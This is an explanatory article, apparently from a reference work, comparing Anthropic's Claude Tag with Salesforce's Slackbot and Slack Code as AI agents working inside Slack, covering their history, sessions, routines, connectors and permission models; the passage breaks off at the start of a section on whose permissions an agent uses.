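# Claude Tag, Slackbot and Slack Code: competing and cooperating AI agents in Slack

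## Slack, its owner and the AI agents inside it

Claude Tag, Slackbot and Slack Code are AI products that work inside Slack, a messaging app that companies use for internal communication. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, makes Claude Tag. Salesforce, the business software company that owns Slack, makes Slackbot and Slack Code. All three involve Claude, and they reached their present form between January and August 2026.

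### Slack and Salesforce

Slack began as an internal tool at Stewart Butterfield's company, which released it to the public in August 2013. It runs on computers and phones, and teams can use a basic version free or pay for more. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that more than 42 million people used it daily in early 2025, but that figure comes from SQ Magazine, not Slack.

A company's area in Slack is its workspace, which Moveworks' *About Slack* compares to a shared hub made up of chat rooms. These chat rooms are called channels, and each usually covers one subject, such as a project, a team or a product launch. Anyone in the workspace can join a public channel, while a private channel admits only invited people (Salesforce, 2021). A reply to a message can start a thread, a side conversation attached to that message, which keeps a long exchange from filling the main channel. Direct messages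 take place outside channels, between two people or in groups of up to eight, according to *Your Guide to Slack*, a manual from CMS, a US federal health agency.

Owners create a Slack workspace and set its permissions, administrators help run it, and members write messages and share files. Some workspaces also admit guests, typically contractors or clients, who see only part of the workspace. An AI agent that reads and writes in Slack has to fit into this arrangement, and the products do this differently.

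Other companies can add apps to Slack. An app can have a name and a picture, post messages, and reply when someone mentions it by typing @ and its name. In December 2025, Salesforce counted more than 2,600 apps from outside companies, including agents from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. Claude is also an app, whereas Slackbot comes with Slack. Anthropic therefore reaches Slack's users through a platform that Salesforce controls.

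Salesforce, founded in 1999, sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which companies use to keep records of their customers, sales and support cases. It bought Slack in 2021 for $27.7 billion, according to The Next Web's *Salesforce gives Slackbot 30 new AI powers* (2026). Salesforce now wants people to use its AI in Slack. Rob Seaman, then Slack's chief product officer, told reporters that Slack would be the "front-end for the majority of these experiences", as quoted in ITPro's *Get used to working with AI teammates in Slack*.

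### Models, chatbots and agents

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to respond to text with text. Claude is a family of such models. By itself, a model cannot open a company's files or send a message.

A chatbot puts a model behind a chat window. Someone types a question, the model produces an answer, and the person decides what to do with it. If the answer is a list of overdue tasks, the person still has to follow up on them.

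An agent adds tools and a loop to a model. The surrounding software gives the model a list of actions it can request, such as searching a folder, querying a database or running code. The model picks an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to pick the next action. The loop continues until the task is finished or the agent needs help from a person.

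Anthropic's documentation for Claude Tag gives an example set in a product launch channel, where an employee named Jordan asks @Claude at 9:02 what is still open. The agent reads 14 threads, compares them with the launch plan in Google Drive, works out who each item is waiting on and drafts a summary. At 9:06 a colleague, Sam, asks it to include some vendor quotes from the previous week. At 9:08 the agent reports that eight items are closed and three are open. The oldest open item is a venue contract that has been with the legal department since the 2nd of the month. Anthropic wrote the example to explain its product, so it shows the intended behavior but isn't evidence of how often the agent gets such a task right.

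The terms "chatbot" and "agent" are used loosely. Salesforce (2026) was already marketing Slackbot as a "personal agent" in January 2026, but The Next Web dated Slackbot's change from conversational assistant to agentic system to 31 March, when Salesforce announced over 30 new features, including the ability to carry out tasks in other companies' tools. The label is a poor guide to a product, and it is more useful to know which systems the software can reach and what it can change there.

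An agent reaches those systems through connectors, which are links that let it read from or act in another system, such as a document store, a calendar or a customer database. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Salesforce describes as an open standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data. A standard helps mainly by reducing the number of links developers have to build. Ten AI products and ten tools would need a hundred links if every pair had its own, but if all of them support one protocol, each needs to implement it only once, for a total of twenty implementations. Salesforce (2025) announced that Claude could read Slack channels, messages and files through Slack's MCP server, the program that offers Slack's contents in the protocol's format.

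Programmers keep a project's code in a repository, often on the hosting service GitHub. To change the code, they edit a separate copy and submit the edit as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues review before merging it into the main version. A coding agent commonly finishes its work by opening a pull request, so a person decides whether to accept the code.

### The products

Claude Tag is Anthropic's agent for Slack. Anyone in a channel can type @Claude and give it a task, and everyone in that channel works with the same Claude, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026). Only organizations on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans can use it. Its documentation, *Work with Claude Tag*, still carried a "public beta" label in October 2026.

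Slackbot is Slack's built-in assistant. It originally handled simple jobs such as displaying notifications (SiliconANGLE, *Salesforce makes revamped Slackbot generally available*, 2026). The new version finds information, summarizes documents and carries out tasks for one person at a time, and it runs on Claude by default.

Agentforce is Salesforce's platform on which companies build and run their own AI agents. A bank, for example, could build one that summarizes a client's portfolio for a financial adviser. Companies can place these agents in Slack alongside their employees. *Salesforce Dreamforce 2026* (Millward, 2026) describes Agentforce as the "digital workforce and agent development layer" of Salesforce's software, which has separate layers for data and applications.

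Slack Code lets a supported coding agent open a code channel when someone mentions the agent on a substantial task. Colleagues can follow the work there, comment on it and review the result. The channel archives itself when the work is done.

Slack Code provides a channel where coding agents work, displays their code changes and previews, and keeps a record afterwards. Despite the similar name, it is not Slack's equivalent of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running code. Slack has not built a coding model, and the agents come mostly from other companies. Slack's own announcement, *Slack Code* (Steigman and Bowman, 2026), lists Claude from Anthropic, Devin from the start-up Cognition, Copilot from GitHub and an agent from the web-hosting company Vercel as available at launch, with OpenAI's ChatGPT to follow. Slack Code works on any Slack plan, but customers need their own access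 to the partner agents (Nuñez, 2026, *Slack wants to drag AI coding out of the terminal*).

### Claude in Slack before Claude Tag

Anthropic had a different kind of Claude app in Slack well before June 2026. The version it announced on 1 October 2025 in *Claude and Slack* (2025) was tied to individual users. After a workspace administrator approved the app, each person signed in with a personal Claude account. People could message Claude directly, open it in a side panel or mention it in a thread. Claude could search only the channels that the person asking could see. When someone called on it in a public thread, it drafted its reply privately, and that person could edit the draft before sharing it.

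The same announcement also introduced a Slack connector, which let people search their Slack messages and files from Claude's own applications, for instance to prepare for a meeting. Anthropic first offered the connector only to Team and Enterprise customers, then extended it to individual Pro and Max subscribers in January 2026. Two weeks after the October launch, Salesforce and Anthropic announced a wider partnership that made Claude a preferred model in Agentforce for regulated industries such as banking and health care.

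In December 2025 Anthropic brought Claude Code into Slack as a research preview. SiliconANGLE reported that the feature extended the existing Claude app, which could now pass tasks to the web version of Claude Code. PYMNTS's *Work Management Platform Slack Adds Claude Code* describes the steps. A user tagged @Claude in a channel or thread. If the message looked like a request for code, Claude Code read the surrounding conversation, chose a repository the user had already given it access to and began to write the change. It posted progress in the thread and finished with a transcript of the session and a pull request ready for review. A bug report could become a proposed fix without anyone leaving the conversation. Colleagues could watch the work, although it still ran under one person's account.

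Claude Tag replaced the app in June 2026. In its glossary, Anthropic calls the older version "legacy" and says it had no memory, did no work unprompted and started afresh with each request. Claude Tag has a shared memory, can act on a schedule and uses accounts that belong to the organization. Individual subscribers on the Pro and Max plans cannot get Claude Tag, and Anthropic still directs them to Claude Code in Slack, which is part of the older arrangement.

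### Timeline

- 1 October 2025: Anthropic announces a Claude app for Slack and a Slack connector for Claude.
- 8 December 2025: Anthropic releases Claude Code in Slack as a research preview.
- 13 January 2026: Salesforce makes the new Slackbot generally available.
- 22 April 2026: OpenAI introduces workspace agents, its own product for multi-step work with a company's tools.
- 23 June 2026: Anthropic launches Claude Tag in beta.
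- 20 August 2026: Slack (2026) announces Slack Code.
- 26 August 2026: Salesforce (2026) and Anthropic announce Claudeforce, an expanded partnership.
- 15–17 September 2026: Salesforce holds Dreamforce, its annual conference, in San Francisco.

### Supplier and rival on one screen

Anthropic supplies the model behind Slackbot, Slack's own assistant, and also sells Claude Tag, which does some of the same work in Slack. Engadget presented the two as rivals in its report on Claude Tag's launch, *Sorry, Slackbot. Claude is taking your job* (Moon, 2026). Seaman, by then Slack's general manager, welcomed Claude Tag, saying that it was "making AI multiplayer", in a statement quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic launches Claude Tag in Slack with plans for wider rollout* (2026). Two months later, in the Claudeforce announcement, Salesforce presented Slackbot, Claude Tag and Slack Code as parts of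 a single partnership, with Slackbot for personal productivity, Claude Tag for team decisions and Slack Code for shared programming. In practice, these roles overlap, since both Slackbot and Claude Tag can search a company's conversations, summarize them and act in other software. An employee whose company has both can ask either one the same question, and a Claude model may well produce both answers.

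## Claude Tag: one agent shared by a whole channel

Claude Tag is an agent shared by everyone in a Slack channel that Claude has joined. Any member can see its work, give it a task, or redirect one that a colleague started. In a private chat with an AI model, by contrast, colleagues who want to build on an answer have to ask the person who opened the chat for a copy.

Anthropic describes this as "one Claude that interacts with everyone" in a channel. Claude uses the same account, access to other systems and notes about the channel in every thread. Its work in each thread runs separately, in what Anthropic calls a session, rather than in a single continuously running program. A busy channel can have several sessions going at once, all under the same name.

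Slack users do not need a Claude account to tag @Claude in a channel, according to Anthropic's *Tag @Claude in. Get results back in the thread*. An Owner, the senior administrator of a company's Claude account, links that account to the Slack workspace once. Anyone in the workspace can then use Claude in the channels it has joined, unless the Owner limits who has access.

Direct messages work differently from channels. A one-to-one message to Claude normally runs on the sender's own Claude account and connectors, much like a private chat. In a group direct message, a few people share the agent without creating a channel, and the agent has the access that an administrator set for the workspace and the organization.

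### How it differs from Cowork and Claude Code

Anthropic's two other agents for long tasks, Cowork and Claude Code, each work for one person. Cowork handles office work such as research and reports. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, it started in Claude's desktop app in January 2026 and reached the web and phones in July, and Anthropic began building it into every Claude conversation on the Pro and Max plans in September. Programmers mostly run Claude Code in a terminal (a window for typed commands) or in a code editor. The comparison below follows Anthropic's *How Claude Tag works* as of July 2026.

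| | Claude Tag | Cowork | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where people use it | Slack channels | Claude's own apps | A terminal or code editor |
| Whose access it uses | Accounts that an administrator set up for the channel | The user's connectors | The user's logins and files |
| Who sees the work | Everyone in the channel | The user | The user |
| Intended use | Work a team should see and steer | Personal research and drafting | Coding in the user's own copy of a project |

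Claude Tag runs on the engine behind the web version of Claude Code, so it can return a working chart or a code change as well as text. The settings differ, however. Anthropic says Claude Tag follows the instruction files in a project's repository but cannot read the preferences on anyone's own computer. Administrators set channel-wide equivalents for most of these, so programmers with different personal setups get the same agent when they tag it in the same channel.

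### One request from start to finish

The launch example in Anthropic's documentation is set in #launch-week, a channel with 19 members. Jordan asks what is still open, and Sam adds a request four minutes later. Anthropic divides a request like this into five steps.

The first is the tag, where Jordan types @Claude and the question in one message at the top level of the channel, outside any thread. The channel has its own session, which reads top-level messages and picks this one up. Because the answer needs some investigation, that session opens a thread under Jordan's message and starts a second session there to do the work.

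Each thread gets its own sandbox, a temporary computer in the cloud where Claude can open documents, run code and edit a copy of a repository. Even if the company has connected nothing else, Claude can read the thread and the channel's history, search the workspace and run code, so someone could post a file of sales figures and get back a chart. Claude can open the launch plan only because an administrator has connected Google Drive to this channel.

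In the third step, the working loop, Claude acknowledges the request at 9:02 and posts a four-item checklist, from reading the open threads to drafting the summary. It ticks off items by editing that message. Slack does not send notifications for edits, so anyone not looking at the thread sees no activity between 9:02 and 9:06. Anthropic advises opening the thread to see whether the checklist has changed. In July, it wrote that Claude would reply if it hit an obstacle. By October, it wrote that Claude would "usually" do so, and pointed to troubleshooting advice for sessions that get stuck.

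Sam's message arrives at 9:06, during this loop. Sam didn't start the task and replies in the thread without typing @Claude again. Claude reads every reply in the thread while its session is active, so it adds the vendor quotes Sam wants to the current task. Jordan doesn't have to approve the change.

In the fourth step, Claude posts the result in the thread at 9:08, where the whole channel can see it. The fifth step is a quiet period, and the service releases the sandbox a few minutes after Claude finishes. The thread stays in Slack, and Anthropic keeps a transcript of the session. If someone replies later, the same session resumes in a new sandbox.

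In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer describes getting a message at 10 pm that roughly 44 tests on a new service were not running. The engineer tagged @Claude, which found that the tests had disappeared that morning when someone turned on a feature flag (a switch for part of a program). Anthropic chose to publish this single case about its own product, so it is weak evidence of how often such searches succeed.

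### What Claude posts back

Claude answers a short question with an ordinary Slack message. For longer work, it can attach a file or chart, keep a standing report up to date by editing it, or publish a web page that anyone with access to the channel can open. It usually delivers code as a draft pull request, with a link in the thread. In Anthropic's example, a team's online checkout has become slow. Claude compares response times before and after that morning's software release, reproduces the slow database query and begins a pull request with a fix.

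Claude can also post outside the thread. If someone in #team-eng asks for a summary in #announcements, Claude posts one there, as long as #announcements is a public channel in the same workspace and Claude is already a member. Under the message, Anthropic adds a line that links to the original thread and names the person who last addressed Claude in it.

### What a thread keeps and what it loses

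Each thread in a channel is a separate session with its own sandbox, which is useful for running tasks in parallel. However, Claude cannot access unfinished work from one thread, such as a half-finished spreadsheet, while working in another. Claude can look through the channel's history and keeps notes on each channel, which a later section describes, but a person who explains something in one thread cannot count on Claude knowing it in the next.

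Files that exist only in the sandbox disappear when the service releases it. Anthropic noted in its July documentation that Claude would recreate them on request, but this takes time and the new files may not match the originals exactly. Anything Claude has posted in Slack, pushed to GitHub or saved in another system remains. For long tasks, Anthropic recommends asking Claude to save drafts and code in such places as it works.

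People often tag Claude after a discussion has been running for a while, and it may then receive only part of the thread. In July, it received at most the first 50 messages, excluding replies by other bots. In a thread of 80 messages written by people, Claude would have missed the last 30, where the group is most likely to have reached its decision. By October, Anthropic no longer gave a number and wrote only that Claude gets a "window" of the thread. It still advised users to repeat anything critical in the message that tags Claude.

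Anthropic describes a similar problem that one of its employees, Hema, had when she asked Claude to turn a Slack discussion into a document for customers. She noticed that a truncated thread had skewed the framing, so she pasted in the fuller context. She shared the fourth version with a colleague about 45 minutes after her first request. She caught the error because she already knew what the discussion covered, and someone using Claude to catch up on an unfamiliar thread would have a harder time spotting it.

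The channel has its own session for messages outside threads. The service replaces this session after about an hour without activity in the channel or its threads, or once the session is about a day old and the channel has gone quiet. Claude stops reading top-level messages when about 100 have arrived since it last posted or replied there, and starts again when someone mentions it. Anthropic describes these figures as approximate defaults that may change.

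A running thread picks up some changes to settings but not others. In July, a thread kept the connections, skills and plugins it had started with (skills are written instructions for particular kinds of task, and plugins are packages of skills). If an administrator connected a customer database at noon, a thread from that morning could never use it. Anthropic has since relaxed this rule, and a new connector now works in a running thread. Claude does not announce it, so someone has to ask for the service by name. A change to the default model takes effect at the next message, unless someone in the thread has already picked a model. Skills, plugins and custom instructions are still fixed when the thread starts, and the sandbox's configuration does not change either. Starting a new thread is the simplest way to pick up every change.

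### Routines

A routine is a standing task that someone gives Claude in a channel. Anthropic's *Set up routines* describes three main types: a job that runs on a schedule, a watch on one or more channels, and a subscription to a pull request. An employee could ask Claude to summarize open threads every weekday at 9 am, or to check three announcement channels daily and post only when something concerns user training. For a pull request, Claude can report when the automated tests finish or a reviewer responds and, if anything failed, tag the person who requested the routine.

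A routine goes through the same loop as a typed request and uses the channel's connections, not those of the person who set it up. Claude Code also has a feature called routines, but those run under an individual's account.

Anyone in the channel can ask Claude to list, change or turn off its routines. Anthropic says a routine continues if its creator leaves the company but stops if someone removes the creator from the channel. A team that reorganizes its channels could therefore lose its Monday report even though no one turned it off. Schedules default to Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), and Claude may guess the time zone if a request says only "9am". Anthropic suggests naming the time zone and then asking Claude what time it scheduled.

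### When two colleagues disagree

Claude could easily accommodate Sam's request in the launch example because it added to Jordan's. Suppose instead that Jordan asks Claude to post the summary, including the overdue venue contract, in #announcements. A minute later, Sam replies that the contract must be left out because the legal department is still negotiating it. Jordan then repeats the original request.

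Jordan started the thread, but Anthropic lets anyone in the channel steer a running session. Claude receives both colleagues' replies as messages about the same task. To take back an instruction, a colleague has to post a new reply. If Jordan edits an earlier message, Claude gets a note with the old and new wording, but the edit does not start a new task. If Jordan deletes a reply, Claude is not told and still has the text it already read.

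A Stop button appears in the thread while Claude is working. Pressing it halts the work but keeps the session, and Claude then posts a line naming the person who pressed it. This is probably Sam's safest move, since it gives Sam and Jordan time to talk before the summary goes out. Stopping or redirecting a session does not by itself take back a message Claude has already posted in another channel, and an objection written under that message in #announcements does not reach the session in #launch-week. The line under Claude's post could also mislead readers, because it names whoever last addressed Claude in the thread. If Sam had asked about something else just before Claude posted, the line could name Sam for a post that Jordan wanted.

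Some people in a channel have less control over Claude than others. On the Enterprise plan, a company can limit Claude Tag to certain roles. When a person without the right role replies in someone else's thread, Claude can read the reply as context but does not act on it, according to Anthropic. By default, Claude is disabled in channels that include guests from outside the company. If an administrator allows the limited "Channel only" mode, guests can give Claude tasks but cannot approve its permission requests, or stop or restart a session.

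Anthropic's guides to sessions and access set no order of priority between two ordinary members such as Jordan and Sam. They do not specify whether the latest instruction wins, whether the person who started the thread has the final word, or whether Claude should pause and ask. The result depends on the model, and users cannot predict it.

A team can write its own rule in the channel's field for standing instructions, which Anthropic ranks above Claude's notes. The rule could give the final word to whoever started the thread. That would help, but instructions only guide how Claude works, while connectors determine what it can do. Unless an administrator has restricted editing, anyone in the channel who belongs to the company's Claude organization can also change the rule, including the two people who disagree.

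Separate threads only delay the clash until the work is done. Jordan and Sam would get two summaries and still have to choose one. With code, each session would edit its own copy of the repository, and a reviewer would have to sort out two competing pull requests.

### Release status in December 2026

Claude Tag was still in public beta in December 2026, more than five months after its launch. Anthropic warns that features may change before general release, and some already have. The rules for edited messages and new connectors had changed by the autumn, so a company that trained its staff on the July rules would have had to correct its advice.

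At launch, Claude Tag ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Administrators now choose a default model for the organization, a workspace or a channel from those the company allows, which include versions of Opus and the cheaper Sonnet. Members can ask Claude to switch models for a single thread, and can normally change the channel's default too. Anthropic's example of a model to request is Claude Opus 5.5, released in September. A default can also follow a model family, so that new threads use the latest version once the company gets it. The footer of each reply shows which model wrote it.

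Claude Tag is still available only in Slack. In June Anthropic said it wanted to bring Claude Tag to other places where teams work. *Anthropic攻入微软腹地*, an article by 董 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, cites a 1 July report by the technology news site The Information that it would soon arrive in Microsoft Teams. No launch had followed by late November, when Anthropic still described Claude Tag as working in Slack. The company's release notes up to 12 November don't mention a Teams version, but they announce Claude Meetings, a separate beta product in which Claude joins Google Meet calls as a visible participant.

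Anthropic phased out the older Claude in Slack app. Administrators could move to Claude Tag from 23 June, and Anthropic's *What is Claude Tag?* and a notice from Slack both gave 3 August 2026 as the date of the general switch. By December, Anthropic listed the old app as retired. Claude Tag kept the @Claude name in Slack but none of the old app's data, and companies had to set up access to their repositories and other tools again. A channel still set to the old version now gets a notice or no reply.

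Individual subscribers' access is less clear. In August, Anthropic was still directing Pro and Max customers to the earlier Claude Code in Slack, but the December migration guide lists it among the things Claude Tag replaces. According to Anthropic, people who mention @Claude in a workspace that no organization has linked now get a reply that the workspace isn't set up for Claude Tag. If that applies to individual subscribers too, they can no longer call on Claude from a Slack channel.

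## Slackbot: a personal assistant built on Claude

Slackbot is a personal assistant that answers one person in private, using information that person is allowed to see. If Jordan had asked Slackbot instead of Claude what was still open before the launch, nobody else in #launch-week would have seen the question or the reply. Slackbot could have drawn on private channels that Jordan belongs to and Sam does not. Sam could not have added the vendor quotes, because only Jordan would have been in the conversation.

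Two colleagues can therefore ask Slackbot the same question and get different answers, each correct given what that person can access. Claude Tag uses the same channel-wide access no matter who asks.

### From fixed rules to a language model

The name Slackbot is much older than the assistant. The original followed fixed rules and could not answer a question that nobody had written a rule for. Slack's guide to it lists reminders, notices to people mentioned in channels they haven't joined, and notices when someone archives a channel. A company could also write custom responses triggered by chosen words, such as replying with the guest password whenever someone typed "wifi".

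*How We Rebuilt Slackbot* (Seaman, 2026) traces the new version to a weekend side project. Slack's staff used early builds in their own work, and a channel for feature requests grew to thousands of members across Salesforce. Customers on the Business+ and Enterprise+ plans began receiving the new Slackbot on 13 January 2026. The rollout to phones was due to finish by 3 March, according to TechRepublic's *Salesforce’s AI Assistant Slackbot Gets General Release* (2026).

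People open Slackbot from an icon at the top of the Slack window and type a request. While it works, it shows its steps, such as running a search or checking a calendar, and the person can press Stop if it is doing the wrong thing. It can read PDFs of up to 100 pages, CSV spreadsheets, images and canvases (Slack's built-in documents). The person has to click a confirmation button before Slackbot adds anything to a shared canvas, according to Slack's help pages.

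### How Slackbot finds its answers

Claude can use a company's conversations only if they are included in its input. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and years of Slack messages will not fit. Most of Slackbot's engineering therefore goes into choosing what to include, which Seaman calls "context engineering".

Slackbot starts by turning a user's question into searches. For "What did we decide about the Q4 budget?", an example from Salesforce's launch announcement, it can use the same filters that people use in Slack's search bar, such as limiting results to messages from the finance director in October. Seaman says early versions relied on basic natural-language searches, which were too imprecise. The biggest improvement, he says, was letting Slackbot run several related searches at once and then build on the results. If a message about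 the budget mentions a spreadsheet, a second round of searches can look for that spreadsheet.

Slack then ranks the results with its own models, separate from Claude, to pick out the relevant data. The ranking depends partly on how closely the person asking works with particular colleagues and channels. Slack (2026) also lists recent conversations, calendars and shared documents among the signals, and a later feature list adds whatever the person has open on screen. Slackbot passes the selected material to Claude, which writes the answer with links to the sources.

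Ranking by familiarity should help with everyday questions, where the answer is usually in a channel the person reads. It could work less well when the answer is in a public channel the person never visits. Seaman reports high satisfaction among Salesforce's employees but doesn't say how often Slackbot's answers are correct, so the links are important for checking them.

Slackbot also searches outside Slack. At launch, its searches covered Salesforce, Google Drive, Box and Confluence, Atlassian's internal documentation tool, according to The Decoder's *Salesforce releases new AI slackbot based on Anthropic's Claude*.

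Slack runs the models inside its own cloud infrastructure and says that the models' developers have no access to customer data. Anthropic runs Claude Tag itself. If a company uses both Slackbot and Claude Tag, Claude models process its Slack messages in two places, under separate terms from Slack and Anthropic.

### Why Salesforce chose Claude

Seaman says Slack chose Claude for its "high-level reasoning". Parker Harris, a co-founder of Salesforce and Slack's chief technology officer, gave VentureBeat a more practical reason. Slack's commercial service meets FedRAMP Moderate, the middle level of a US government security standard for cloud services, so that federal agencies can use it. When work on the new Slackbot began, Anthropic was "the only provider that could give us a compliant LLM" (large language model), Harris said in *Salesforce rolls out new Slackbot AI agent*.

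Harris's account suggests that Slack chose Claude partly because no competitor was eligible at the time. He did not expect that to last. He said Slack would support more providers during 2026, planned to use Google's Gemini "for some things" and considered OpenAI a possibility. The Decoder also reported that Salesforce was testing alternatives.

None of this had visibly displaced Claude by the end of the year. In late November 2026, Salesforce's *Slackbot, the AI teammate for everyone* still described Slackbot as "powered by Claude", without giving a version. The same page mentioned ChatGPT and Gemini as separate agents that Slackbot can call on, not as models that power it. On 2 December, Salesforce (2026) and OpenAI announced ChatGPTforce, a partnership that brings Salesforce's data into ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, looked forward to bringing "our models to more Salesforce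 products", but the companies announced no change of model for Slackbot.

Speech is an exception, because Salesforce uses Resonance, a family of models that its own researchers trained, for voice interactions in Slack and its other products. The company presented Resonance at Dreamforce in *Voice Models* (2026).

### What Salesforce added in 2026

Salesforce tends to announce Slackbot's features well before customers get them. In January it listed scheduling meetings among Slackbot's uses, but TechRepublic listed meeting booking as a feature still to come. TechFinitive's *Slackbot to become “indispensable colleague” claims Slack’s General Manager* reports ten features that Seaman picked out of the March announcement, including deep research, in which Slackbot investigates an open-ended question across company data and the web. Slack released deep research on 26 August.

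Most of the features Slackbot gained in spring let it take actions as well as answer questions. In April it became able to send direct messages, create channels and run tasks on a schedule, according to Slack (2026). Enterprise+ customers could also have it draft emails and add calendar events in Google's and Microsoft's software. At the same time, Slack introduced skills for Slackbot to handle repeated jobs such as preparing for a meeting. In May Slackbot began to create and update Salesforce records. It shows a preview of each change and saves it only after the person approves.

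The MCP client extended this to other companies' software, letting Slackbot read from and act in those products. Slack's MCP server works in the opposite direction. When Slack made the client generally available, it listed more than 20 partner apps, including Box, Canva, Linear and Zoom. In one of Slack's examples, an engineering manager asks which Linear tickets are blocking a release and whether there are related incidents in PagerDuty, an alert system. The accompanying list of apps still marked PagerDuty as "coming soon", so customers could not yet have tried that part of the example.

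In July Salesforce gave Slackbot access to more of its software. Slackbot could already read and edit Salesforce records, but most large customers have customized Salesforce heavily, with their own record types, extra fields and automated workflows. New MCP servers let Slackbot work with these customizations. Salesforce also connected Slackbot to Tableau, its charting and data analysis software, and to Data 360, which combines a company's data about each customer into one profile. *Connect Slack to Salesforce with Hosted MCP Servers* (Ozil and Mao, 2026) points out that, until then, a developer would have had to build a custom app to offer sales staff all this in Slack.

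A sales manager can now ask Slackbot for the team's open deals, have it flag the risky ones and turn the answer into a canvas for the team. Ryan Gavin, Slack's chief marketing officer, told SiliconANGLE (*Salesforce enhances Slackbot with connectors to the entire platform ecosystem*, 2026) that "anything you can do in Salesforce" was now possible through Slackbot. But as late as 23 November, Slack still wrote on its product page that Slackbot would "soon" work across Agentforce, Tableau and Salesforce data. That sentence may be out of date, since other parts of the page describe Slackbot updating customer records. A company would do well to test the connections it needs before relying on either statement.

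In August, Slackbot gained Big mode, a full-screen version for long research and writing. In September, it also became available inside Lightning, Salesforce's main web interface, where employees can ask it about the record on screen. Slack (2026) gives the example of checking a delayed order. At Dreamforce that month, Salesforce announced two-way voice chat for Slack (Moore, *You'll soon be able to talk to Slack*, 2026). People could already dictate requests to Slackbot, and the new feature is meant to let it reply aloud.

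Since November, a Slackbot task can start automatically when something happens in Slack. For example, a support worker could add an emoji reaction to a customer's message, and Slackbot would summarize the message and draft a reply for the worker to check. Slack's post on the feature, in Releasebot's *Slack Release Notes* (2026), lists calendar and Salesforce events as the next triggers.

### Handing work to Agentforce

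Agentforce agents were available in Slack before the new Slackbot. In October 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Salesforce had embedded agents with access to customer records in Slack, where employees could ask them questions as they would a colleague. This works well with two or three agents, but in a company with dozens, employees would need to know which one handles expenses and which one handles late deliveries.

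Salesforce wants people to ask Slackbot, which then finds the right agent. Salesforce had only promised this in January, but the MCP client has since made it possible. BusinessGhana's *Salesforce announces an AI heavy makeover for Slack with 30 new features* quotes a Salesforce statement that Slackbot can now "route work or prompt questions to Agentforce or any agent or app".

A bank might build an Agentforce agent to summarize clients' portfolios. An adviser can use this agent without knowing it exists, by asking Slackbot to prepare for a client meeting. Slackbot looks through the apps and agents available to it, selects the portfolio agent and sends it the request. The agent consults the bank's records, following the bank's instructions, and returns a summary. Slackbot combines this with recent Slack messages about the client and replies to the adviser.

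Neither Slack nor Salesforce explains in its announcements of these features how Slackbot chooses between two agents that could do the same job. The adviser might also struggle to tell whether a wrong figure came from the portfolio agent, Slackbot's search or the final write-up. Slackbot shows its steps and sources, which should help if people look at them.

Companies that want a more predictable hand-off can choose the agent in advance with Workflow Builder, Slack's tool for automating routine processes without code. Since November, it has had a step that opens a conversation with Slackbot or a particular agent. The person who designs the workflow picks the agent, instead of Slackbot. When an AI step produces text for another system, Slack automatically adds a review step, and someone has to approve the text before the workflow sends it.

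### Where Slackbot and Claude Tag do the same job

The two products overlap most in everyday office work. The table compares them as of early December 2026.

| Task | Slackbot | Claude Tag |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizing a discussion | Private reply, from anything the person asking can see | Reply in the thread, visible to the channel |
| Searching for information | Slack, connected apps and the web, within that person's access | Slack and the systems that an administrator connected to the channel |
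| Drafting a document | A draft for one person, who can then share it | A draft that anyone in the channel can ask Claude to change |
| Updating records | Salesforce records after a preview and approval; other systems through MCP apps | Systems that an administrator connected to the channel |
| Recurring jobs | Tasks that a person sets up | Routines that anyone in the channel can change |
| Charts and reports | Charts, and interactive dashboards that people can pin to a channel | Charts, files and web pages, which Claude can produce by running code |
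| Writing and testing software | Not among its listed functions | Yes, in a sandbox, usually ending in a pull request |
| Sales data | Ready-made connections to Salesforce, Tableau and Data 360 | Only if an administrator connects the source |

For the first three tasks, the better choice depends mainly on who needs the answer. Slackbot works well for someone back from a week's holiday who wants a private summary from all their channels. A team that has to agree on a launch date gains more from a summary everyone can see and correct.

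The products differ more clearly in coding. Salesforce groups Slackbot's abilities into eight areas, from calendar management to customer records, and software development isn't one of them. Slackbot can build a calculator or a poll on request, but someone who wants to fix a faulty checkout page needs Claude Tag or another coding agent. Slackbot can pass such a request to Claude, which Salesforce lists among the agents available to it.

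Slackbot has the advantage with sales data. It comes with a connection to Salesforce's customer records that already accounts for each company's own fields and rules, and Salesforce is well placed to keep that connection working because it makes both products. Claude Tag can also work with customer records once an administrator has connected them.

### From "your agent" to the team's

At the launch in January, Slack presented Slackbot as strictly personal. "It is your agent. It is not for your teams," Gavin said in The AI Economy's *Meet Slackbot, Your New Worksidekick*. By the autumn, Slack was calling Slackbot an "AI teammate for the whole team". Claude Tag had come out in between. Gavin had already used the word "teammate" at the launch, but for an assistant that served one person.

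Many of the changes make it easier to share work done with Slackbot, but the assistant itself remains personal. An employee can forward a well-written prompt to a channel, post an answer there or pin a dashboard that colleagues can sort and filter. Since August, a manager can also bundle several skills and give them to a team. Slack (2026) described this as Slackbot "scaling with your team, not just answering one person at a time". But everyone who uses a shared skill still runs it in their own conversation, with their own access.

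Tagging Slackbot into a channel would be a bigger step. A person would type its name in a discussion, and Slackbot would read the thread and reply there for everyone, much as Claude Tag does. It is unclear whether customers can do this yet. Salesforce's product page presents it as an existing feature, as Slack's page did in October. The 23 November version of Slack's page labelled it "coming soon" in two places but not in others. Salesforce's page inviting people to tag Slackbot into a channel also promises that their interactions with it "aren't visible to anyone else". That can be true only if the promise covers private conversations and not the channel.

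Slack had an earlier assistant, Channel Expert, that answered questions where everyone in the channel could read the exchange. It was one of the Agentforce agents from October 2025 and drew its answers from the channel's own messages. Slack now labels it "legacy".

Besides exchanging one-to-one messages, Claude Tag can show one person a private suggestion for something it might do. If that person accepts, Claude posts a message telling everyone in the thread. Slackbot's work, by contrast, stays private until its user chooses to share it.

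Salesforce wrote its permissions wording with that private starting point in mind. It promises that an agent will not bring up data in a channel unless the "interacting employee" has access to it, but others in the channel may not have the same access. If a sales director tags Slackbot into a channel of 40 people and asks about a client, Slackbot could base its answer on the director's permissions, and all 40 people would read it.

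## Whose permissions an agent uses

An AI agent can open a document or change a record only through an account that has permission to do so. Slackbot uses the permissions of the person who asks. In a channel, Claude Tag uses accounts that an administrator has set up for Claude, so an employee can get an answer about a document they cannot open themselves.

### Acting as the user

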